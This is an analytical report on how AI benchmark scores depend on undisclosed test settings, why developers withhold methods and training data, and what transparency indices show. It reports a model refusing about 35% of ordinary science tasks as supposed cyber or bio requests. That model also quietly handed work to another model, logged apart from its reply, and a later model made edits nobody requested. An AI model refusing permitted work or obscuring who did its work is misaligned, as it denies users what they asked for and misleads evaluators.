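# Corporate opacity in AI evaluation and the demand for standard model documentation

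## What a reader needs to know to interpret an AI test score

The companies that train and release AI models also run most of the tests by which the public judges those models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors publish scores with each release, but they often publish much less about how they ran the tests, what data they trained the model on, and what the model wrote while working towards its answers. Critics want standard documentation, a fixed set of facts that every developer would release with every model, so that outsiders could check a score and compare it with another company's. The debate is over how much developers withhold, whether their reasons are good, and whether fuller documentation would make them answerable for their claims.

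### How a score comes about

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. The tester puts each question into a prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and sends it to the model. A program then finds the chosen letter in the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model got right. Other benchmarks need more complex scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, the model works on problems from real software projects, and the tester runs automatic checks on its code. On SimpleQA, a second language model grades the answers.

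Anyone who runs a benchmark must choose the test settings: the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the output limit and the scoring method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found a different prompt in each of four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. The programs' default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. These differences did little harm in this case. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and chance alone could explain the spread. If the model's true accuracy is 77%, the standard error of one run on the benchmark's 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points.

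Settings matter far more for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent works inside a harness (Epoch calls it a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

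A larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

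The likely mechanism emerged at the end of July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on the same games that OpenAI was puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the harness then in use. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

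None of these scores is wrong. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The problem arises when someone compares a score from one with a score from the other. A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote on Astra's harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. By then the comparison had spread widely, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat.

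A reader also needs to know which model produced the score and which safeguards it had. In September 2026, Anthropic released one trained model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block some risky requests, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused about 35% of the tasks in a test described in DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It mistook science questions for requests about cybersecurity or biology and handed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The handover appeared in a separate log and not in the reply, so a tester who skipped the log would have credited Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8.

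### One attempt or three

The number of attempts is the easiest setting to overlook, and simple arithmetic shows its effect. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of solving each benchmark question on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. The tester gives it three attempts per question and can then choose among several scoring rules.

| What counts as a solved question | Calculation | Score |
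|---|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeds | 0.6 | 60% |
| At least two of three attempts succeed | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ | 64.8% |
| Any of three attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.4³ | 93.6% |
| All three attempts succeed | 0.6³ | 21.6% |

The model is the same in every row. A reader who sees only "93.6%" cannot tell which rule the developer used, and would probably rank this model above a rival that scores 70% on a single attempt, even though the rival is better when both get one attempt. The 93.6% figure is useful to a programmer with automatic checks, who can let the model try three times and keep the version that passes. A patient with three conflicting answers to a medical question has no such check, so the 60% is a much better guide for that patient.

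A reader who knows one of these figures also cannot work out the others, so whoever ran the test has to report them. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would be 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96.2%. But real tasks vary in difficulty. On a benchmark of scientific computing, Anthropic found that a given model solved about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Further attempts add little on tasks like those. In the extreme case, where the invented model always solved the same 60% of the questions and never solved the rest, it would score 60% on three attempts as well as on one.

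Developers also differ in which scores they report across levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works before it answers. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives the best score at any effort level. Anthropic's default is to report the average of five trials at maximum effort. These conventions can produce different results because more effort sometimes lowers a score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher levels it made small edits that nobody had requested, which the benchmark counts as failures. Anthropic reported the medium-effort score instead of its default and explained why.

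### Who ran the test, and what the model had already seen

The public sees scores in launch announcements, model cards and system cards. A model card is a structured description of a model's uses, training, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, focused on safety tests, that some developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and the chapter on general capabilities begins only after page 160. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is also mostly about safety. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and the safeguards against each.

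Model and system cards are long but not easy to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 of these cards, totaling about 476,000 words. They found that developers often test different things, and that when two cards share a benchmark, the version, tools or settings may differ.

Most results in such documents are first-party, meaning that the model's own developer reports them. Results from anyone else are third-party. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of its evaluations in-house. Where both kinds of result exist, they often agree. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for a selection of leading models with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of them. But in an older case, from October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI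 measured 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

A third-party score is no more useful than a first-party one if its settings are missing. Some outside testers publish them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the effort level, the temperature and an output limit of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* includes the effort setting in its title.

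Even with good test settings, a model may have seen the questions before. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which the test data also appears in the training data, and describes three ways it arises. Benchmark creators post their questions online, where developers collect training data. Benchmark creators also build questions from public material, such as Wikipedia, that developers have already collected. And anyone who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to its developer, who may store them and later train on them. A model with high overlap can score well from memory and do worse on new problems of the same kind.

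Two recent disclosures show how hard it is to tell whether a model saw test material during training. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, the last month its training data covered. The model scored 91.33% without tools. Anthropic warned that the training data might include some of the papers and said it had not checked. OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Overlap between the original test and the training data may explain part of these drops, but the new tasks may also be harder, and nobody without access to the training data can separate the two explanations.

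### What companies withhold and what nobody knows

A company can withhold three kinds of information about a test. The first is its test methods: the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring code. Without these, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether two scores are comparable. The second is reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some companies give users only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the trace. Astra scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's test with a store of reasoning that the foundation could not read. Without the trace, a tester has less evidence on whether the model worked out an answer or found a way round the task. The third is training data. Anthropic describes its own as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This description is too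 general for anyone to measure how much the training data overlaps with a test.

Lack of understanding is a separate problem from lack of disclosure. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. No engineer writes down the steps the finished model takes from question to answer, and nobody, including the developer, can yet fully explain them. Publishing the test code, the traces and all the data would not close that gap. Only research can, and it would be unfair to accuse a developer of hiding what it does not know. But the developer does know how many attempts it allowed the model, so this gap does not excuse leaving that number out.

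An outside reader can easily confuse a weakness in a model with an effect of the settings used to test it. Two settings that could easily have been documented explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on simple puzzle games, which at first looked like an odd gap in the model's abilities.

### Who needs the missing information

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and groups the complaints by their consequences: people cannot repeat the tests, cannot find or interpret the results, or cannot hold anyone accountable for them. Which of these problems matters most depends on the reader.

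Buyers want to know how a model will perform in their own conditions. A law firm that will ask each question once needs the one-attempt score, at an effort level it can afford. It also needs the cost of the test run, which does not always rise with the score. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost about $19,000 and 62.7% in one that cost about $26,000.

A downstream provider, a company that builds its own product on another company's model, needs to know the harness and the connection settings to get the performance it is paying for. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test in which the model serves a simulated customer, through MiniMax's own interface than through the generic one that many programmers use. A provider that chose the generic interface without knowing this would ship a much weaker product and might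 well blame the model.

Researchers can check whether a reported gain is real by running the test again, but they need the exact prompts, the scoring code and the list of tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with the test infrastructure. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild existing software, because the original programs did not reliably pass their own tests. Both exclusions are defensible, but a researcher who reran the full set without knowing about them would get a different score and not know why.

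Regulators have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which can reverse the choice of scoring rule. Because an attacker can keep trying, the more relevant scores for a dangerous skill are the score within several attempts and the score with safeguards switched off. Regulators also have to compare companies, which Dhar and colleagues note is difficult while each company reports in its own format.

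The people a model affects are usually not its customers. A job applicant whose application a model helped to sort did not choose the model and will probably never open its system card. To contest a decision, the applicant could use a record of which languages and situations the developer tested and where the model failed. A claim that a model supports many languages does not show which ones the developer tested, so Dhar and colleagues want each report to list the languages. They also want each report to come with a procedure for challenging its claims, a named team to respond, and published time limits for a reply.

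## Why developers withhold information: their stated reasons and the economics of disclosure

Developers already have most of the information these readers need, and some have explained why they withhold it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, contains the best-known refusal. The company declined to describe the model's architecture (including its size), the hardware and computing power behind it, how the dataset was built, or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

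OpenAI was more forthcoming about its tests. It published scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, the number of worked examples in each benchmark's prompt, and the results of checks for train-test overlap. It said that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, were in the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. But outsiders could not confirm the other overlap checks without the training data, which OpenAI withheld.

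The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding information (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected that to change as models became more capable, and said the same at Stanford University in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Most of the argument, though, was about open-sourcing, which lets anyone download a model and run it. That is a much bigger step than reporting how many attempts a model had at a test, so a good reason not to open-source a model may not be a reason to withhold such details.

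For later years, the fullest record of companies' reasons comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies' disclosures by university researchers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that developers cited legal exposure when asked about data, and trade secrets when asked about model details. In other cases they did not have the information, or a computing supplier or customer held it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also lists companies' reasons for not taking part. One said it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. Neither edition names the companies behind most of these reasons, so the record does not show how common each one is. In 2026, Anthropic described its training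 data as a "proprietary mix", which suggests that trade secrecy is still one of the reasons.

### Trade secrets

A developer may spend years learning which data to collect and how to train on it. If rivals could read what it learned and skip the failed attempts, developers would have less reason to pay for the research. Sutskever made roughly this case for GPT-4, which had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce and which many other companies wanted to match. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold details about computing power because they see their investment in it as a competitive advantage. xAI has made a trade-secret argument in its court challenge to California's training-data law. Fear of copying is one reason developers hide reasoning traces.

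The trade secrecy argument is stronger for some information than for other information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes that trade secrecy cannot excuse withholding that undermines accountability when innovation does not depend on the secret. That rule would easily protect a new method for filtering training data, but not the number of attempts behind a benchmark score, since knowing that number would not help a rival build a model. Harnesses are a harder case because a good one can itself be a product. But when OpenAI explained its low score on ARC-AGI-3, readers needed only a plain description of what the harness kept and deleted to understand the result.

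### Copyright suits

Vincent asked Sutskever whether fear of lawsuits was another reason for hiding the training data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

The legal risk is large. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion. In Kadrey v. Meta, authors sued the company for training its models on their books. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, opens by observing that AI companies, not just Meta, have been "unable to resist the temptation" to train on protected works, since a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its data.

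Meta won that ruling in June 2025, but the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, ties the result to the plaintiffs' failure to produce evidence that Meta's model would dilute the market for their books with competing works. A later plaintiff with better evidence might win, and a published list of the books in a training set would help that plaintiff get started. A developer that published such a list would also take on the risk alone, while rivals that published nothing would remain harder to sue.

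These reasons help explain why developers withhold information, but they are weaker as a justification. Courts are supposed to decide whether the training was lawful, but authors cannot bring the question to court if they cannot find out whether a developer used their books. In January 2025, the judge in the Meta case rejected the company's attempt to keep parts of the court filings secret. The order, reproduced in the blog post *Told You Once Already* (2025), describes the request as "designed to avoid negative publicity". The judge pointed to a Meta employee's warning that press coverage of a dataset the company knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". According to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025), the authors suing Meta also alleged that an employee had admitted removing copyright information from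 the pirated books to conceal infringement.

The order concerned court papers rather than model documentation, and one employee's message is not enough to establish the motives of a whole industry. Internal evidence like this is rare, however, and the worry recorded in the message is about journalists and regulators, not competitors.

Fear of liability can also discourage companies from reporting safety tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published account of its risks could help an injured customer sue.

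### Dangerous details and leaked questions

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs questions, correct answers and a marking scheme, which together may amount to part of the instructions for making one. A list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do the same. Keeping such material secret protects the public, and the case for secrecy grows stronger as models improve.

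Most of the information in a test report is of little use to an attacker, including how many attempts the tester allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and who ran the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends the familiar practice of redacting sensitive passages and publishing the rest. Companies can sometimes disclose more than their general position suggests. In their responses to the index, Anthropic and Google both defended some omissions on security grounds, but both described how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in enough detail to earn the point for that item. Secrecy also harms safety, because outsiders who cannot study a model cannot help to fix it. Sutskever accepted that this objection had merit.

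Developers have a good reason to keep even harmless test questions private, because published questions can end up in training data, as BIG-bench questions did by accident at OpenAI. This does not justify withholding the settings, the scoring rule, a few sample questions or an estimate of train-test overlap. Readers need those details even more when they cannot see the test itself.

### Time and sign-off

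Documentation takes work, and companies now release models in quick succession. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* identifies coordination as a key barrier, especially in large companies, where lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives may all have to approve a disclosure. For the 2025 edition, companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with extensions of up to two weeks. Even large companies fall behind. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

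Developers can fairly object to the cost of a long report that someone must research from scratch, but the objection is weak for test settings, which they already know. The expensive part is approval, but a company that approved a standard list once would not have to argue about each item at every release.

### What a regulator or vetted evaluator could see

Several of these reasons apply to publication but not to confidential disclosure. A regulator does not sell a rival model, so a developer can show it a trade secret without losing customers, provided the regulator keeps the secret. Biosecurity officials can read a dangerous test without making it public. An outside evaluator can inspect private questions, or hold a set that the developer never sees. OpenAI accepted the principle in 2023, when it promised further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition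 and safety against scientific openness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that some developers said they already gave customers much more information than they gave the public. It also notes that the EU AI Act provides for disclosure to governments and downstream clients as well as to the public.

Information disclosed in confidence can still leak, and the risk is greater with an evaluator who also works for competitors than with a government office. A confidential report also takes nearly as long to write as a public one, so confidentiality does little to answer the objection about cost. Fear of copyright lawsuits is the weakest reason for withholding information from regulators. A company with that fear may want to hide its data sources from regulators most of all, but this doesn't justify withholding them.

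### The unravelling argument

Economists have argued that none of this should matter much, because buyers will infer low quality from a company's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the case in 1981, and Dranove and Jin (2010) summarise it in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The best seller discloses its quality to stand out from the rest. The second-best is then the best of those still silent, so it has the same incentive, and so on. Buyers learn to assume the worst of silent sellers, and every seller discloses except perhaps the worst, which gains nothing either way.

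Suppose ten firms sell products with qualities from 1 to 10. Each firm knows its own product's quality. Buyers know the range and will pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If a firm stays silent about its quality, buyers price its product at the average quality of all the silent firms' products. A firm that would earn the same whether or not it disclosed stays silent.

If nobody discloses, every firm gets $5.50. When disclosure is free, firms 6 to 10 can do better by proving their quality. That leaves firms 1 to 5 silent, with an average value of $3, so firms 4 and 5 disclose next. The average falls to $2 and firm 3 discloses, then to $1.50 and firm 2 discloses. Only firm 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer its quality.

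The process stops earlier if disclosure costs money.

| Cost of disclosing | Firms that disclose, in order | Firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6–10, then 4–5, then 3, then 2 | 1 | $1 |
| $1 | 7–10, then 5–6, then 4 | 1–3 | $2 |
| $3 | 9–10, then 8 | 1–7 | $4 |

If disclosure costs $1, firm 3 would keep $2 by proving its quality, the same amount it gets by staying silent. If firms 1 to k are silent, their average quality is (k + 1)/2. With a disclosure cost of c, firm k, the best of them, discloses only if k − c is more than this average, so it stays silent when k is no more than 2c + 1. Each extra dollar of cost therefore silences two more firms, and at $4.50 no firm discloses.

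### Where the argument fails for AI

The argument assumes that sellers can prove what they disclose. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom's later account, also deals with verifiable information. If buyers cannot verify a claim, firm 1 can claim a quality of 10 as easily as firm 10 can, buyers learn nothing from the claim, and the price goes back to $5.50. Some AI claims can be checked, and Epoch AI's GPQA measurements mostly matched the developers' own. But nobody can properly check a score without the test settings, or an overlap estimate without the training data. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* compares decision-making AI to credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. This weakens the case for leaving documentation to the market. Competition can force companies to disclose only if buyers can check what they say, and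 checking claims about AI often requires the documentation that is missing.

Buyers must also treat silence as bad news, and in experiments many people do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants, the senders, decide whether to reveal private information to others, the receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the ten-firm example, suppose half the buyers always price a silent firm at $5.50, and a firm earns the average of what the two groups would pay. Firms 1 to 4 then stay silent even though disclosure is free. Firm 4 gets $4 if it proves its quality and the same if it stays silent, since $4 is the average of the trusting buyers' $5.50 and the sceptics' $2.50.

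*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the AI market. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about quality used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing each system's accuracy helped participants avoid the bad ones, even though a second measure, the quality of its data, stayed hidden. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated. Participants who saw both measures still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. One accurate measure seems to help considerably, but complete information does not guarantee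 good choices. However, the experimenters decided what to reveal and the numbers were true, whereas real developers choose which benchmarks to publish.

Even a sceptical buyer may be unable to tell why a developer has not disclosed a result. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists uncertainty about whether the seller has any evidence to disclose as one of the known obstacles to unravelling. A developer that reports no overlap figure may have found an embarrassing one or may never have looked. Anthropic said it had not checked one set of mathematics problems for overlap, but a less candid company could omit this, and buyers would not know whether it had checked.

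Disclosure also helps rivals, which makes it more costly, probably most of all for the companies with the best methods. Suppose disclosure costs each of the ten firms half the value of its product, so that better firms, which have more worth copying, lose more. Firm 10 would keep only $5 after disclosing, less than the $5.50 it gets by staying silent. No firm discloses, including the one with the best product. A leading developer's secrecy about training is therefore weak evidence that it has something shameful to hide. Secrecy about the number of attempts is more suspicious, since rivals would gain little from knowing it.

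Openness can help a competitor in other ways besides copying. Standard test results would make models easier to compare, and customers who can compare easily may push prices down. Hotz and Xiao showed that when products differ in several ways and buyers want different things, the prospect of lower prices can deter even high-quality firms from disclosing information that is free to disclose.

Stanford HAI concludes from the wide spread of index scores that companies' own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that disclosure is possible, but companies do not all face the same incentives. IBM sells mainly to businesses and put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, so it may have had less to lose by disclosing than a developer with a far more expensive model.

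Failed unravelling does not by itself justify a law requiring disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that requiring disclosure is wasteful when firms stay silent only because of its cost. In the example with a $3 cost, firms 1 to 7 together earn $28, which is what their products are worth. Forcing them all to disclose would cost $21 and only move money from the weaker firms to the stronger ones. Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies, and an AI developer might avoid tests it expects to go badly.

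These objections are weakest for test settings. Developers already know their settings and can publish them at little cost. Publishing them also does more than shift money from one party to another, because a hospital or law firm that misreads a score may choose the wrong model. A rule that only required developers to report the settings behind scores they chose to publish would still let them skip tests that might embarrass them, so regulators who want particular safety tests would have to require those tests as well.

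## Counting what companies disclose: indices and audits of published results

If competition forced companies to disclose, their documents would contain the information, and several research groups have checked whether they do. Some groups listed facts that a developer should publish and checked which ones they could find. Others started from published scores and looked for the settings used to produce them. All of them found large gaps, but a gap can also mean that the researchers missed something or that the company never had the information.

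### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run since 2023. Foundation models are large, general models that companies build other products on. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, each on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles incidents. One indicator is whether the developer measures and discloses train-test overlap, and another is whether it has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its capability tests.

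The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports that addressed every indicator. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team wrote the reports itself from public sources. Two team members independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could object or publish more information. These exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

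So a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap exists because the human searchers missed public information about those six. When the team also ran an AI agent over the same sources, it found relevant information they had missed on about 13 indicators per company. But the six companies also did worse on indicators that need little searching, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. They averaged 3.5 points on six such indicators, against 4.6 for the companies that wrote their own reports.

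| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
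| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

The 2025 scores form three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. The next seven, from Anthropic down to Alibaba, averaged 36, and the bottom three averaged 15. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do before building on a model. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the index but still scored below the average, so releasing weights does not guarantee a good score.

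IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Almost all of the company's answers copy the format of the sample answers that the team sent out with the indicators. IBM may have taken the exercise more seriously than its competitors. The match also suggests that companies find it easier to disclose when they have an example of a sufficient answer.

### Results without the means to check them

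Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap. Companies disclosed less about safety testing. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but outsiders could not repeat any of those tests.

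Companies disclosed even less about training data. On the five indicators for the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, the average company earned 15% of the points, and eight companies earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported licensing deals at other developers.

Some of the blanks are certainly deliberate, because the companies confirmed them. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information behind 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. These account for about half of the points each company missed. The rest are harder to interpret, because a company may have said too little to earn the point or published something that nobody found.

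### What the fall in scores can and cannot show

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The 2025 drop was 17 points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. Most of the movement could have causes other than the industry becoming more open for a year and then less so.

The 2024 and 2025 editions of the index scored different sets of companies. Nine companies appear in both, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. Much of that drop came from Mistral, which lost 37 points, while the other eight lost about two points on average. The five developers that left the index had averaged in the low sixties, and the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

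That small average change combines large movements in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The nine companies' scores ranged from 41 to 75 in 2024 and from 18 to 95 in 2025. The scores are much stronger evidence that the companies have grown further apart than that they have all become more secretive.

The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones and nine are unchanged. Many are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as general as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier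 holds the missing information. The net effect of these changes is unknown because the 2024 answers have not been rescored under the 2025 rules.

The rise in 2024 is no easier to interpret. In 2023 the team searched for the information itself, and in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports for the first time. In the process, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This benefited the public, but because the disclosures came at the team's request, they are weak evidence that companies had become more open in general.

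Two findings hold despite these objections. The share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 14 of 19 in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing specific facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure a year later. Not every lost point reflects new secrecy, though. Mistral lost one because its flagship changed from a model with public weights in 2024 to a different model without them in 2025.

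### The same questions for every model

Holding the questions fixed gives a fairer view of the trend. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 indicators, all concerning pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. They then compared releases with their predecessors in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later releases lost 38 points and gained 28 in total, a slight net decline that averages less than half a point per release.

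The details are more worrying than the average. DeepSeek's models scored 6 out of 24 three times in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave each one's share. It published no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, although it resumed describing its data processing with Llama 3.1. A total score can hide such gains and losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family with unusually open training data and code, both scored 17, but the newer model had gained three points and lost three others.

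None of the 41 entries earned the point for train-test overlap. Some developers had measured it, but only on selected benchmarks, which did not meet the standard. For the 14 entries with open training data and code, outsiders can often measure the overlap themselves.

Islam and Zaman's method makes finding a decline more likely. They assessed each model's documents as they stood in 2026, so older models had had longer to accumulate papers and data descriptions. They also gave a later report no credit for information in an earlier one unless the later report stated that the information still applied. This rule is strict but sensible, since readers can't tell whether an old description of the data is still true. A larger limit is that the study leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, since all 41 entries have weights that anyone can download.

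### Agents have less documentation than the models inside them

People increasingly use these models through agents that can browse the web, edit files or make purchases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products. They wrote "None found" where they found no such information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. A developer with "None found" under safety testing may therefore have run tests without publishing them.

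Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of all other entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety facts, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each.

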